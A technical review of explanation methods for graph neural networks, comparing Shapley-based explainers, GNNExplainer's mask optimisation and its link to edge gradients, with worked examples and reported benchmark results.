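*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) adapts KernelSHAP to graphs. To explain the prediction for one node, it treats that node's features and all the other nodes as players. For each coalition, it builds an altered graph in which absent features take their average values and absent nodes lose all their links. It then runs the GNN on many such graphs and, as in KernelSHAP, computes the scores with a weighted linear regression.

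Cutting links can make a distant node appear to have no effect. A node three steps from the target, for example, has no route to it when it is the only node in the coalition. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features, so a node left out of two coalitions can be isolated in one and connected, with average features, in the other.

To save time, GraphSVX drops nodes too far away to affect the prediction and features whose values are close to their average. The remaining $B$ features and $D$ nodes still form $2^{B+D}$ coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this to $2^B + 2^D$ by varying the features with all other nodes absent, and varying the nodes with all features present. With ten of each, the number falls from 1,048,576 to 2,048.

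Duval and Malliaros found identical explanations with this shortcut in their tests, but it changes how joint effects are divided. In the model $2a + 3ab$, let a be a feature of the target and b a neighbour, both equal to 1 when present. The shortcut scores a with the neighbour absent, where it adds 2, and b with the feature present, where it adds 3. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, so the shortcut gives the neighbour all the credit for the joint term. Their proof that the regression yields Shapley values also assumes a linear model and independent features, and most GNNs are not linear.

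Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX by adding random features and nodes to two citation networks and retraining the models. GraphSVX's explanations included almost none of these additions. This result supports GraphSVX only if the models ignored the noise. As evidence that they did, Duval and Malliaros report that an attention network gave the random nodes an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for ordinary nodes. That is nearly three quarters as much, so a faithful explanation might have to include some of the random nodes.

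### Scoring edges

*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) treats the edges of the computation graph as the players and removes a player by deleting its edge. It first discards edges whose messages cannot reach the target within the available layers. For a two-layer model on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, this removes 78 edges per explanation on average. About 159 remain, far too many to calculate Shapley values exactly.

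GNNShap differs from GraphSVX mainly in how it samples coalitions. The KernelSHAP weights favour very small and very large coalitions, and GraphSVX spends its budget on those first, so it may never reach the middle sizes. GNNShap multiplies the weight of one coalition by the number of coalitions of that size. For size $s$ and $n$ edges, the total is

$$\rho_s = \frac{n-1}{s\,(n-s)}$$

GNNShap then gives each coalition size a share of the samples in proportion to $\rho_s$. With 30 edges and 25,000 samples, about 420 samples go to coalitions of 15 edges. Coalitions of one edge get a share of more than 3,000 samples, but only 30 such coalitions exist, so GNNShap redistributes the surplus to other sizes.

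GNNShap saves time by joining many altered graphs into one large disconnected graph and running the GNN on all of them together. It explained the predictions for 100 papers in Cora in 6.7 seconds, using 10,000 samples for each. GNNExplainer took 96 seconds and GraphSVX took 908. Deleting the ten edges that GNNShap ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 0.206 on average, compared with 0.178 for GraphSVX and 0.032 for GNNExplainer.

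The comparison with GraphSVX isn't quite even, because GraphSVX used only 1,000 samples and Akkas had to convert its node scores into edge scores by averaging the two ends of each edge. A fairer test used GraphSVX's sampling scheme inside GNNShap with 10,000 samples. The result for the top ten edges was then almost the same, at 0.200. But deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of edges changed the prediction by 0.062 with GraphSVX's scheme and by 0.009 with GNNShap's. On Cora, the middle-sized coalitions therefore helped mainly to identify unimportant edges. Akkas acknowledges that the sampling does not guarantee the accuracy of the scores.

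Edge scores can be negative, which is useful when an edge misleads the model. Akkas (2025), in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, describes a paper in Cora whose most influential edge lowers the probability of the predicted class. An explainer that gives only non-negative scores could rank this edge first without showing that it lowers the probability. Akkas averaged each edge's signed scores over all the predictions it could affect and deleted the lowest-scoring 80% of Cora's edges. The model's accuracy fell by less than 2%.

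### Searching for a connected subgraph

Akal used SubgraphX alongside GNNExplainer. Both explainers return a small part of the graph as the explanation, but SubgraphX uses a Shapley value to choose that part. Yuan and colleagues designed it to return only connected subgraphs because scattered nodes and edges are hard to interpret.

The number of connected subgraphs is usually too large to check them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search starts with the whole graph. Each step removes one node and its edges, and if the graph falls apart, SubgraphX keeps the largest piece. A pass ends when the remaining subgraph is small enough. At each step, SubgraphX chooses the removal with the highest value of

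$$Q + \lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C}$$

Here $R$ is the score of the subgraph left by the removal, and $Q$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier passes reached through that removal. $C$ counts how often earlier passes chose this removal, the sum counts all choices made from the same point, and $\lambda$ sets how much the search explores. Rarely tried removals get a bonus, which matters less as the search goes on. In the experiments, SubgraphX ran 20 passes and returned the highest-scoring final subgraph.

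SubgraphX scores a subgraph by treating it as a single player. The other players are the nodes within $L$ steps of it, where $L$ is the number of layers. SubgraphX samples 100 coalitions of these nodes, sets the features of absent nodes to zero, and averages the change in the prediction when the subgraph is added.

This score does not show how much each node in the subgraph contributed. In the example with p and q, zeroing gives both p alone and the pair a score of 2. Node q can therefore be part of a top-scoring subgraph even though its Shapley value is zero.

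SubgraphX's search is slow. In Yuan and colleagues' test on 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer took 16.2. Removing SubgraphX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's. On Cora, SubgraphX needed more than 6,000 seconds for 15 papers, and Akkas left it out of the comparison. SubgraphX ran five times faster when it considered removing only the 12 most-connected nodes at each step than when it considered only the 12 least-connected, but the drop in probability was 0.61 instead of 0.66.

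TopoSHAP replaces the tree search with a simpler procedure that starts with all the nodes and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the model's score least. For 25 atoms, this takes at most 325 runs of the model. TopoSHAP also estimates ordinary Shapley values for the nodes from 128 orderings of them. On four sets of molecules with known motifs, Papillon and Miolane compared both outputs with those of other explainers, including PGExplainer, which trains a network on many graphs to score edges. The table gives each method's average overlap with the motif, using whichever architecture, GCN or GIN, gave that method the better result.

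| Method | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Alkane-carbonyl | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoSHAP, greedy removal | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33–0.67 |
| TopoSHAP, Shapley values | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 3.3–4.0 |
| SubgraphX | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 21–52 |
| PGExplainer | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.21 | under 0.01, plus training |
| GNNExplainer | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80–0.82 |
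| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |

Greedy removal was 64 to 112 times faster than SubgraphX, but its subgraphs overlapped less with the motif on the fluoride-carbonyl molecules. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best subgraph, because it never restores a node it has removed.

Overlap with a motif measures only how plausible an explanation is, since a model may have learned to rely on other atoms. Papillon and Miolane found signs of this in a second experiment, with models that represent rings as separate objects alongside atoms and bonds. In 74% to 100% of the molecules, depending on the dataset and the ring features, greedy removal found a set that was the same size as the known motif but that the model scored higher.

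The ring experiment also showed that the removal rule left some information about a removed atom in its ring, because the models usually described each ring by the sum of its atoms' features. Papillon and Miolane trained new models in which the bonds and rings carried no such information. The overlap of the greedy explanations rose from 0.51 to 0.73 for benzene and also rose for two of the other three datasets.

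### Exact values from limited reach

Sampling is not always necessary, because a node in a GNN can affect only part of the calculation. Muschalik and colleagues use this fact in GraphSHAP-IQ, a method that computes exact Shapley values for nodes in graph classification. They begin by splitting the model's output into interactions. The interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when every node in $S$ is present:

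$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the example with p and q, deletion gives interactions of 4 for p, 0 for q, and 2 − 4 − 0 = −2 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so p gets 4 − 1 = 3 and q gets 0 − 1 = −1. Under zeroing, the pair has no interaction, so q scores zero.

In a model with $\ell$ layers, a set of nodes can interact in one node's final embedding only if the whole set lies within $\ell$ steps of that node. If the model then sums or averages the embeddings and applies a linear output layer, these operations create no new interactions. Any set that doesn't lie within $\ell$ steps of a single node therefore has an interaction of exactly zero, and GraphSHAP-IQ can skip it.

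For a one-layer model on a graph of 30 nodes in a line, the only sets that matter are the empty set, the 30 single nodes, the 57 pairs no more than two steps apart, and the 28 runs of three. This makes 116 evaluations instead of more than a billion. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 evaluations. The reduction disappears if one node is linked to all the others, because every set then lies within that node's neighborhood.

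Interactions can also show joint effects that single scores do not. For a model that recognises benzene, the largest positive interaction in one molecule was among all six ring atoms. Shapley values divide that contribution equally among the six, so they do not show that the model's output depends on the complete ring.

The method is exact only when the model's final stage is linear. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced that stage with a small nonlinear network, the model performed about as well, but interactions appeared between atoms too far apart for any single node to reach them all. They warn that many Shapley-based explainers for graphs assume such interactions are negligible. SubgraphX's limit of $L$ steps is an approximation even with a linear final stage, because two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can interact through a node halfway between them.

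### Models built for easier attribution

Another way to get exact scores is to change the model. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces APEX, which computes Integrated Gradients exactly. Integrated Gradients is a continuous relative of the Shapley value, and most implementations approximate its average derivative from a limited number of points on the path from a baseline to the input.

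APEX avoids the approximation by using a GNN built only from polynomials. Each block of the network squares some of its values, so $L$ blocks give a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$, and its derivative along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical rule, integrates such a polynomial exactly with $2^{L-1}$ points, which is eight points for four blocks.

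The model $2a + 3ab$ has degree two, so one point halfway along the path is enough to compute Integrated Gradients exactly. At $a = b = 1/2$, the derivatives are $2 + 3/2 = 3.5$ for $a$ and $3/2 = 1.5$ for $b$, which equal the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ, as they do for $a^2b$, so APEX is exact for Integrated Gradients but not for SHAP.

Compared with a standard GIN, the polynomial models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four datasets and gained slightly on a fifth. APEX gives features signed scores and adds them up to score each node. On all five datasets, removing APEX's top-ranked nodes changed predictions more than removing those chosen by five other explainers, including Integrated Gradients with 50 points. Feng and colleagues credit the combination of model and method, so the result does not isolate the benefit of exact integration.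 The guarantee of exactness excludes models with common components such as ReLU activations, batch normalisation or softmax attention, so APEX cannot give exact scores for most existing GNNs. It also doesn't score edges, because it keeps the graph's structure fixed.

SHAPExplainer, the post-hoc method in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, uses the structure of graph kernel networks. For each learned pattern, such a network sums the similarity between the pattern and every node's neighbourhood, then predicts from these totals. SHAPExplainer treats the patterns as players, so there are far fewer players than nodes in a large graph. It then divides each pattern's SHAP value among the neighbourhoods in proportion to their similarity to the pattern. If a pattern has a SHAP value of 6 and a total similarity of 12, a neighbourhood that contributed 4 of the 12 gets 2.

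SHAPExplainer can be much faster than ordinary Shapley sampling. On synthetic graphs with known motifs, it took 0.19 seconds per explanation for one kernel network, while sampling took 23 seconds, and its overlap with the motif was 0.49, compared with 0.20 for sampling. For a second kernel network, it was more than 400 times faster, with about the same overlap. These are best-case overlaps, because the researchers chose the cut-off for important nodes that matched the motif best. SHAPExplainer was slower on a related type of model that must first search for suitable subgraphs, taking 47 seconds, compared with 3.6 for sampling.

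SHAPExplainer gives up some detail for speed. It assigns each neighbourhood's score to the node at its centre, even if the match with the pattern came mostly from the surrounding nodes. Its proportional division is also not a Shapley division among nodes, since the method never removes a node from the graph to see how the prediction changes.

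## GNNExplainer and the explanatory subgraph

GNNExplainer searches for an explanatory subgraph instead of dividing credit among the inputs. It adjusts a weight on every edge at once, whereas SubgraphX compares whole subgraphs. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced it as the first general method for explaining GNNs, and it works with almost any message-passing architecture.

### From mutual information to cross-entropy

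Ying and colleagues define importance by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a subgraph $G_S$ with selected features $X_S$ and the model's label $Y$, the objective is

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K_M$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. $K_M$ limits the size of the subgraph.

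The trained model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every candidate subgraph. Maximising mutual information therefore means minimising the other term, the conditional entropy. This is the uncertainty that remains in the model's output when it receives only the subgraph:

$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid G_S, X_S)\,\log P(c \mid G_S, X_S)$$

A small example shows why low uncertainty is not quite the right goal. A model assigns a bank account a probability of fraud $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum of contributions from three neighbours: +3 from r, +2 from s and −4 from t. Here $z = 1$, so the probability of fraud is 0.73. Suppose the explanation can keep only one edge.

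| Edge kept | $z$ | Probability of fraud | Entropy | $-\log P(\text{fraud})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.049 |
| s | 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| t | −4 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 4.018 |

Entropy is lowest for t, because with t alone the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the account being honest. Minimizing entropy would therefore select t to explain the fraud prediction, even though t is the strongest evidence against it. GNNExplainer avoids this in practice by replacing the conditional entropy with the cross-entropy in the last column, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the predicted class and is lowest for r.

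The replacement also makes GNNExplainer push the probability of the predicted class as high as it can instead of matching its original level, because cross-entropy keeps falling as that probability rises. If the explanation can keep two edges, keeping r and s raises the probability of fraud to 0.993. This makes fraud look almost certain, although the model's original prediction was fairly uncertain.

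### From subgraphs to a soft mask

There are usually too many subgraphs to try one by one, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and runs the model on the weighted graph. These weights form a soft mask, whereas a hard mask has only zeros and ones. In the form that He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang give in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* for the most widely used implementations, GNNExplainer minimises

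$$-\log P(\hat y \mid \Omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{e} \omega_e \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{e} h(\omega_e)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $\Omega$ is the whole mask, $|E|$ is the number of edges and $h(\omega) = -\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$. The term with $\alpha$ penalises large explanations. The term with $\beta$ penalises weights near one half, and so pushes them towards 0 or 1.

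The weights start at random values around one half, and gradient descent changes all of them in small steps. When all three weights in the example are exactly one half, $z$ is 0.5 and the probability of fraud is 0.62. The cross-entropy then changes by −1.13 per unit of r, −0.76 per unit of s and +1.51 per unit of t, so gradient descent raises r and s and lowers t. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 steps for each explanation. In this example, the weights approach 1, 1 and 0.

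The size penalty also removes weak evidence in favour of the prediction. Once r and s have raised the probability to 0.993, increasing the weight of a fourth neighbour that contributes +0.5 would lower the cross-entropy at a rate of only about 0.003. Ying and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the penalty outweighs this benefit and the neighbour's weight falls.

GNNExplainer learns a second mask for node features. Multiplying a feature by zero would not reveal its importance if its actual value is already close to zero. Ying and colleagues therefore replace masked features with random draws from the values that occur in the data:

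$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

$Z$ is the random draw, $F$ is the feature mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A feature with a mask value of 1 keeps its actual value, and one with a mask value of 0 takes its value from $Z$. SHAP's interventional average fills in missing features in much the same way.

### What the approximations cost

Each weight can also be read as the probability that a random subgraph includes the edge. Ideally, GNNExplainer would run the model on many such subgraphs and average the results, but it runs the model once on the average graph instead. Ying and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function's value at the average. If the objective is convex, the inequality makes the value on the average graph a lower bound on the intended average, not an upper bound as they write, so making this value small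 does not ensure that the average is small.

The gap can be large. If a single edge contributes +4 to $z$ and has a weight of one half, then on the average graph $z$ is 2 and the cross-entropy is 0.13. But half of the random subgraphs include the edge and have a cross-entropy of 0.02, while the other half omit it and have a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the average is 0.36. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, and rely instead on their finding that the procedure usually reaches good explanations. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* raises a similar issue for self-explaining GNNs, where extracting the right subgraph also requires an accurate approximation over the distribution of subgraphs.

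The edge probabilities are also independent, which limits what the mask can express. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *GNNExplainer* (2019), one reviewer gave the example of a prediction that needs either the edges a–b and b–c or the edges a–d and d–c. If each of the four edges has a probability of one half, only 7 of the 16 equally likely subgraphs contain a complete path. GNNExplainer can keep one path and omit the other, or keep both without showing that one would be enough. The reviewer also noted that the paper does not measure how closely the independent version approximates the original objective.

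Fractional weights cause another problem. The model learned from graphs in which an edge is either present or absent, and an edge at half strength may have an effect that neither state has. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call this the "introduced evidence" problem. In a model with several layers, for example, messages may cross the same edge twice, so the output can depend on the square of the edge's weight $\omega$. If the edge's effect on $z$ is $4\omega - 4\omega^2$, it is 0 when the edge is absent or fully present, and 1 at half strength. Gradient descent would move the weight toward one half, although the edge makes no difference in any real graph.

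The penalty on intermediate weights reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that every weight ends up near 0 or 1. *Zorro* (2021) proposes hard masks instead and describes soft masks as harder to interpret because they leave many edges with some weight.

To turn the mask into a subgraph, Ying and colleagues use the highest cut-off that keeps at least $K_M$ elements. They then keep the connected component that contains the target node or, for graph classification, the largest connected component. The model never processes this final subgraph during the search, so a low loss on the soft mask does not guarantee that the subgraph preserves the prediction. Checking this requires running the model on the subgraph.

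The limit $K_M$ also affects the explanation. Ying and colleagues set it to 10 for real data and to the size of the known answer for synthetic graphs. The NeurIPS reviewers called the cut-off arbitrary and asked whether a small limit would force simple explanations made up mostly of immediate neighbours. A limit of 10 leaves out a third of the edges when a prediction depends on 15, and can add edges the model hardly used when it depends on 4.

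### The tests of 2019

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on synthetic graphs in which a planted pattern, or motif, determines the labels of its nodes. They attached 80 copies of a motif to a larger base graph and trained a GNN to recognise each node's role with at least 95% accuracy. They then treated the motif's edges as the correct explanation and scored how well each explainer ranked those edges above the rest, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

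| Dataset | Base graph | Motif | GNNExplainer | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph with 300 nodes | five-node "house" | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs joined | five-node "house" | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with eight levels | six-node cycle | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree with eight levels | three-by-three grid | 0.875 | 0.612 | 0.667 |

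The paper's headline improvement of up to 43% comes from comparing GNNExplainer's 0.875 with the attention baseline's 0.612 on Tree-Grid. The attention scores came from a separately trained attention network, so they explain a different model. On the other datasets, GNNExplainer scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the gradient baseline.

The molecule test used 4,337 compounds, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacteria. Ying and colleagues showed example explanations that contained a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists associate with mutagenic compounds. The Reddit test used 2,000 discussions, and the example explanations of question-and-answer threads showed two or three experts connected to many other users. Ying and colleagues did not score the explanations numerically in either test.

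Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, later objected to the carbon ring because rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules and so can't distinguish the classes. They counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as correct. A highlighted ring therefore counted as correct in the earlier paper but as a mistake in theirs, and neither judgment depended on whether the model had used the ring.

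These results made GNNExplainer the standard method, but its advantage over simple gradients did not hold up well. He et al. cite later comparisons in which gradient saliency was a consistently strong baseline and often outperformed more sophisticated explainers.

Luo and colleagues also introduced PGExplainer, which learns one mask generator for many predictions. The generator is a small neural network that takes the model's internal representations of an edge's two end nodes, plus that of the target node in node classification, and outputs a score for keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer samples masks with weights close to 0 or 1, which limits introduced evidence, and minimises the same cross-entropy over many examples. Once trained, it can explain new cases without further optimisation, whereas GNNExplainer has to run a new optimisation for each prediction. Luo and colleagues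 report that it ranked motif edges up to 13.0% better than the leading earlier method on node classification and up to 24.7% better on graph classification. PGExplainer does not explain node features, and its explanation of one case depends partly on the other cases in its training set.

### The link to edge gradients

He and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, GNNExplainer's elaborate optimisation gives nearly the same answer as the simple rule of keeping edges with a positive gradient and dropping the rest. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as the edge's weight increases.

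Their first proposition concerns a two-class GNN with no bias terms and one linear layer that sums the messages from a node's neighbours. It states that the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the neighbours that contribute positively to the predicted class. The output $z$ is the sum of the contributions kept, and the cross-entropy $-\log\sigma(z)$ falls as $z$ rises, so the best subgraph includes every positive contribution and no negative one. In the fraud example, this subgraph contains r and s.

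The second proposition allows more layers. If the gradient for an edge is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, the best weight is 1, and if it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. As before, this is because $z$ then moves in only one direction as the weight changes, and the cross-entropy moves in the opposite direction.

Both results depend on assumptions that real models often violate. He and colleagues analyse binary classification with summed messages. The second proposition considers one edge at a time with the others fixed, although GNNExplainer changes all the weights together. The proposition also requires the gradient to keep the same sign over the whole range. Neither proposition includes the two penalties, which He and colleagues analyse separately.

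The size penalty pushes every weight down by a constant amount. The penalty on intermediate weights pushes weights above one half up and weights below one half down, and has no effect at exactly one half. According to He and colleagues, this second penalty on average only speeds up a movement that the gradient has already started.

For an edge with almost no effect on the output, however, the random starting weight can decide whether the weight moves towards 1 or 0. With $\alpha = 0.005$, $\beta = 1$ and 20 edges, a weight of 0.55 gets an upward push of 0.010 from the penalty on intermediate weights and a downward push of 0.005 from the size penalty, so it rises towards 1. If the same edge starts at 0.45, both penalties push it towards 0. Two runs on the same model and prediction can therefore disagree about such an edge.

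He and colleagues tested the first proposition on a task that fits its assumptions. They generated graphs of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and the rest grey, and trained a one-layer linear GNN to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The model made no errors on the test graph. They compared the masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional and 0 when they have no edge in common. The average similarity between the masks from GNNExplainer and those from the positive-gradient rule was 0.9979.

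For this test, He and colleagues counted a gradient as positive only if it exceeded 0.001, the same value as the size penalty. Edges to grey nodes have gradients very close to zero, so the size penalty makes GNNExplainer discard them. They also switched off the penalty on intermediate weights. The near-perfect match therefore confirms the theory under the conditions most favorable to it. When they added green nodes and a third class, the similarity was 0.9977.

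### Evidence against the prediction

In the red and blue task, a node with three red neighbours and one blue neighbour belongs to the red class. The blue neighbour counts against that prediction, and a grey neighbour has no influence. GNNExplainer gives both a weight near zero, because dropping the blue neighbour makes the red class more probable and dropping the grey one reduces the size penalty. The mask therefore can't show which of the two counts against the prediction.

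In Akal's study of intensive care patients, for example, a GNNExplainer explanation of a high-risk prediction would omit a neighbouring patient who lowered the predicted risk of death, just as it would omit a neighbour who had no effect. A clinician could not tell from the explanation whether any evidence in the patient's favour had affected the prediction.

He and colleagues point out that one remedy for binary classification is to run GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target. In the fraud example, the second run minimises $-\log P(\text{honest})$, so every gradient changes sign and the mask keeps t and drops r and s. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives +1 for r, +1 for s and −1 for t. On the red and blue task, the difference between the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9741 with the actual signed edge gradients.

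The subtraction recovers the direction of each neighbour's influence but not its strength. The contributions in the fraud example were +3, +2 and −4, but the combined mask gives all three the same magnitude. With more than two classes, the analyst also has to choose the alternative class. He et al. found that edge gradients no longer marked other colours as negative in their three-colour task, because the model could learn positive evidence for each class separately.

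### Deeper models and real data

The infection task is further from the theory. He and colleagues generated random graphs, each with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and trained a four-layer GNN to predict how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one. The model, which has nonlinear layers and six classes, again made no errors on the test graph. The similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule fell to 0.8472.

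That is still high, but unrelated masks can also have high cosine similarity when all their weights are positive. If the rule keeps every edge, a mask of random weights between 0 and 1 has an expected similarity to it of about 0.87. If the rule keeps half the edges, the expected similarity is about 0.61. He et al. therefore included random masks as a baseline. A value like 0.85 is strong evidence that the mask and the rule are related only if the rule discards a substantial share of the edges.

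For real data, He and colleagues trained GCN, GAT (a graph attention network) and GIN models with one to five layers on eight datasets. Five datasets, including Cora, were for node classification, and three were for classifying graphs of molecules, proteins and sentences. For one paper in Cora and a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.9570. From the averages over all the test cases, they conclude that GNNExplainer is largely insensitive to the size of the gradients. They suggest this is partly why plain edge gradients, which keep that information, outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets. The node classifiers' accuracy ranged from 24% to 84%, but this does not undermine the comparison, because both explainers always explained the same model.

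He et al. also checked how often the key assumption holds. They lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for almost all edges in graph classification but only a small percentage in node classification, where the percentage was slightly higher in models with more nonlinear layers.

The second proposition therefore establishes little about GNNExplainer on most graph classifiers. If an edge's gradient changes sign, its best weight may lie between 0 and 1, or its weight may end up at 0 or 1 depending on where it started. He and colleagues still observed similar masks. They suggest that the penalties, by pushing weights towards 0 or 1, may lead GNNExplainer to keep edges whose gradient is positive at full weight, even if it becomes negative at lower weights. This explanation is plausible but unproven, which matters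 for Higgins and colleagues' breast cancer model and the molecule models in the 2019 tests because they are all graph classifiers.

The same paper has a cleaner result for explanations that score each edge separately in every layer. A linear GNN's output depends linearly on an edge's weight in a single layer, because a message can cross the edge only once in that layer. The gradient is therefore constant and equals the change in output when the edge is removed, so gradients and occlusion give identical scores. In each layer, these scores add up to the output. With nonlinear layers the two methods agree only approximately, but He and colleagues found very similar scores on the infection task.

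These links bear on corroboration, because two explainers that both follow the sign of the gradient can agree for that reason alone.

### Accurate models with different explanations

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) examined how much GNNExplainer's feature scores vary between equally accurate models. They generated two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes each. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links connect random pairs of nodes, so most nodes have a similar number of links. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, which creates a few large hubs.

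Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other), and its core number (how densely connected its surroundings are). Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to four layers. For each of these 12 combinations, they also trained one version with a different random seed, which sets the model's initial weights, and one with 16-dimensional embeddings, making 36 models in total. All the models reached 100% accuracy.

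The explanations still differed widely. Degree, which the researchers expected to matter most, was often no more important than core number or the neighbours' average degree, and in the GCN models it was usually less important. The scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the embedding size and the seed. They varied most from graph to graph in the GIN models. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant, which the researchers expected because both kinds of graph have little clustering.

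A harder task gave similar results. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov took four real networks, ranging from 500 airports to 20,906 parts of the internet, and made 300 randomised copies of each. Of these, 100 preserved only the numbers of nodes and links, 100 also preserved every node's degree, and 100 preserved all of this as well as how often nodes of different degrees are linked. The models again identified the three types perfectly. For the airport network, GCN and GAT models gave the clustering coefficient noticeable importance in the copies that preserved the most structure, while GIN models gave it almost none in any copies. Degree was always important in GIN models with one layer, but with more layers its importance dropped sharply in the two types that preserve it.

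Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer's feature scores can't support general claims about what distinguishes the classes. Their evidence supports this, but it is weaker support for their other conclusion, that GNNExplainer itself is unstable. A new seed produced a new trained model, and two models can reach perfect accuracy by relying on different features, in which case a faithful explainer should give different scores. The researchers recognise that the variation could come from the models, GNNExplainer or both, but their design doesn't separate these causes.

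The mismatch with theory is also less damaging than it appears. When each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, practically every node has a core number of 3, while an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density has a range of core numbers. A model could therefore use core number to distinguish the two without using degree, and an explainer that ranked core number first would be right about that model. These graphs also contain no small subgraph that identifies their type, so the study tests GNNExplainer's feature mask on a task unsuited to its main output, the explanatory subgraph.

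Other explainers also give different results across seeds. *GRAFT* (2026), which introduces a method for ranking features over a whole model, compared the features selected with different seeds, using the same overlap measure as TopoSHAP. The overlap was 1.00 for GIN on the Squirrel dataset and 0.90 for GCN on Cora, but only 0.11 for GAT on the citation network CiteSeer. A baseline that selected the most frequent features scored 1.00 every time because it did not use the model, so high stability does not show that an explanation is faithful.

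Running GNNExplainer with several seeds on one unchanged model would show how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer itself. Any differences between runs would come from the mask's random starting weights and the random draws that replace masked features.

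## Dividing credit and finding a sufficient part are different questions

SHAP and GNNExplainer can both work as intended on the same prediction and still pick out different inputs, because they answer different questions.

One question is how much of the output is due to each input. In terms of the value function $v$, the Shapley values answer it by dividing the whole change in output among the set $N$ of all inputs:

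$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The other question is which small part of the input is enough to keep the prediction. The smallest sufficient part is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(S) \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the lowest output that still counts as the same prediction. GNNExplainer's objective is a variant of this problem, and *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as capturing the sufficiency of an explanation.

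*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove inputs, which output to study, and how to summarise the results. Dividing credit and selecting a subset are two ways to summarise. Two explainers can therefore run a model on the same altered inputs, get the same outputs, and report different explanations.

### Either neighbour or both neighbours

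Suppose a bank account has two suspicious neighbours, p and q. One model flags the account if at least one of them is present, and another flags it only if both are. Both models output 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise.

| | Either neighbour is enough | Both neighbours are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with p only, or q only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
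| **Effect of removing one neighbour** | 0 each | 1 each |
| **Smallest sufficient part** | p or q | p and q |
| **Smallest part whose removal changes the prediction** | p and q | p or q |

In the either-neighbour model, the neighbour that enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. In the both-neighbours model, the 1 is added by the second neighbour instead. Each neighbour enters first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half in both models.

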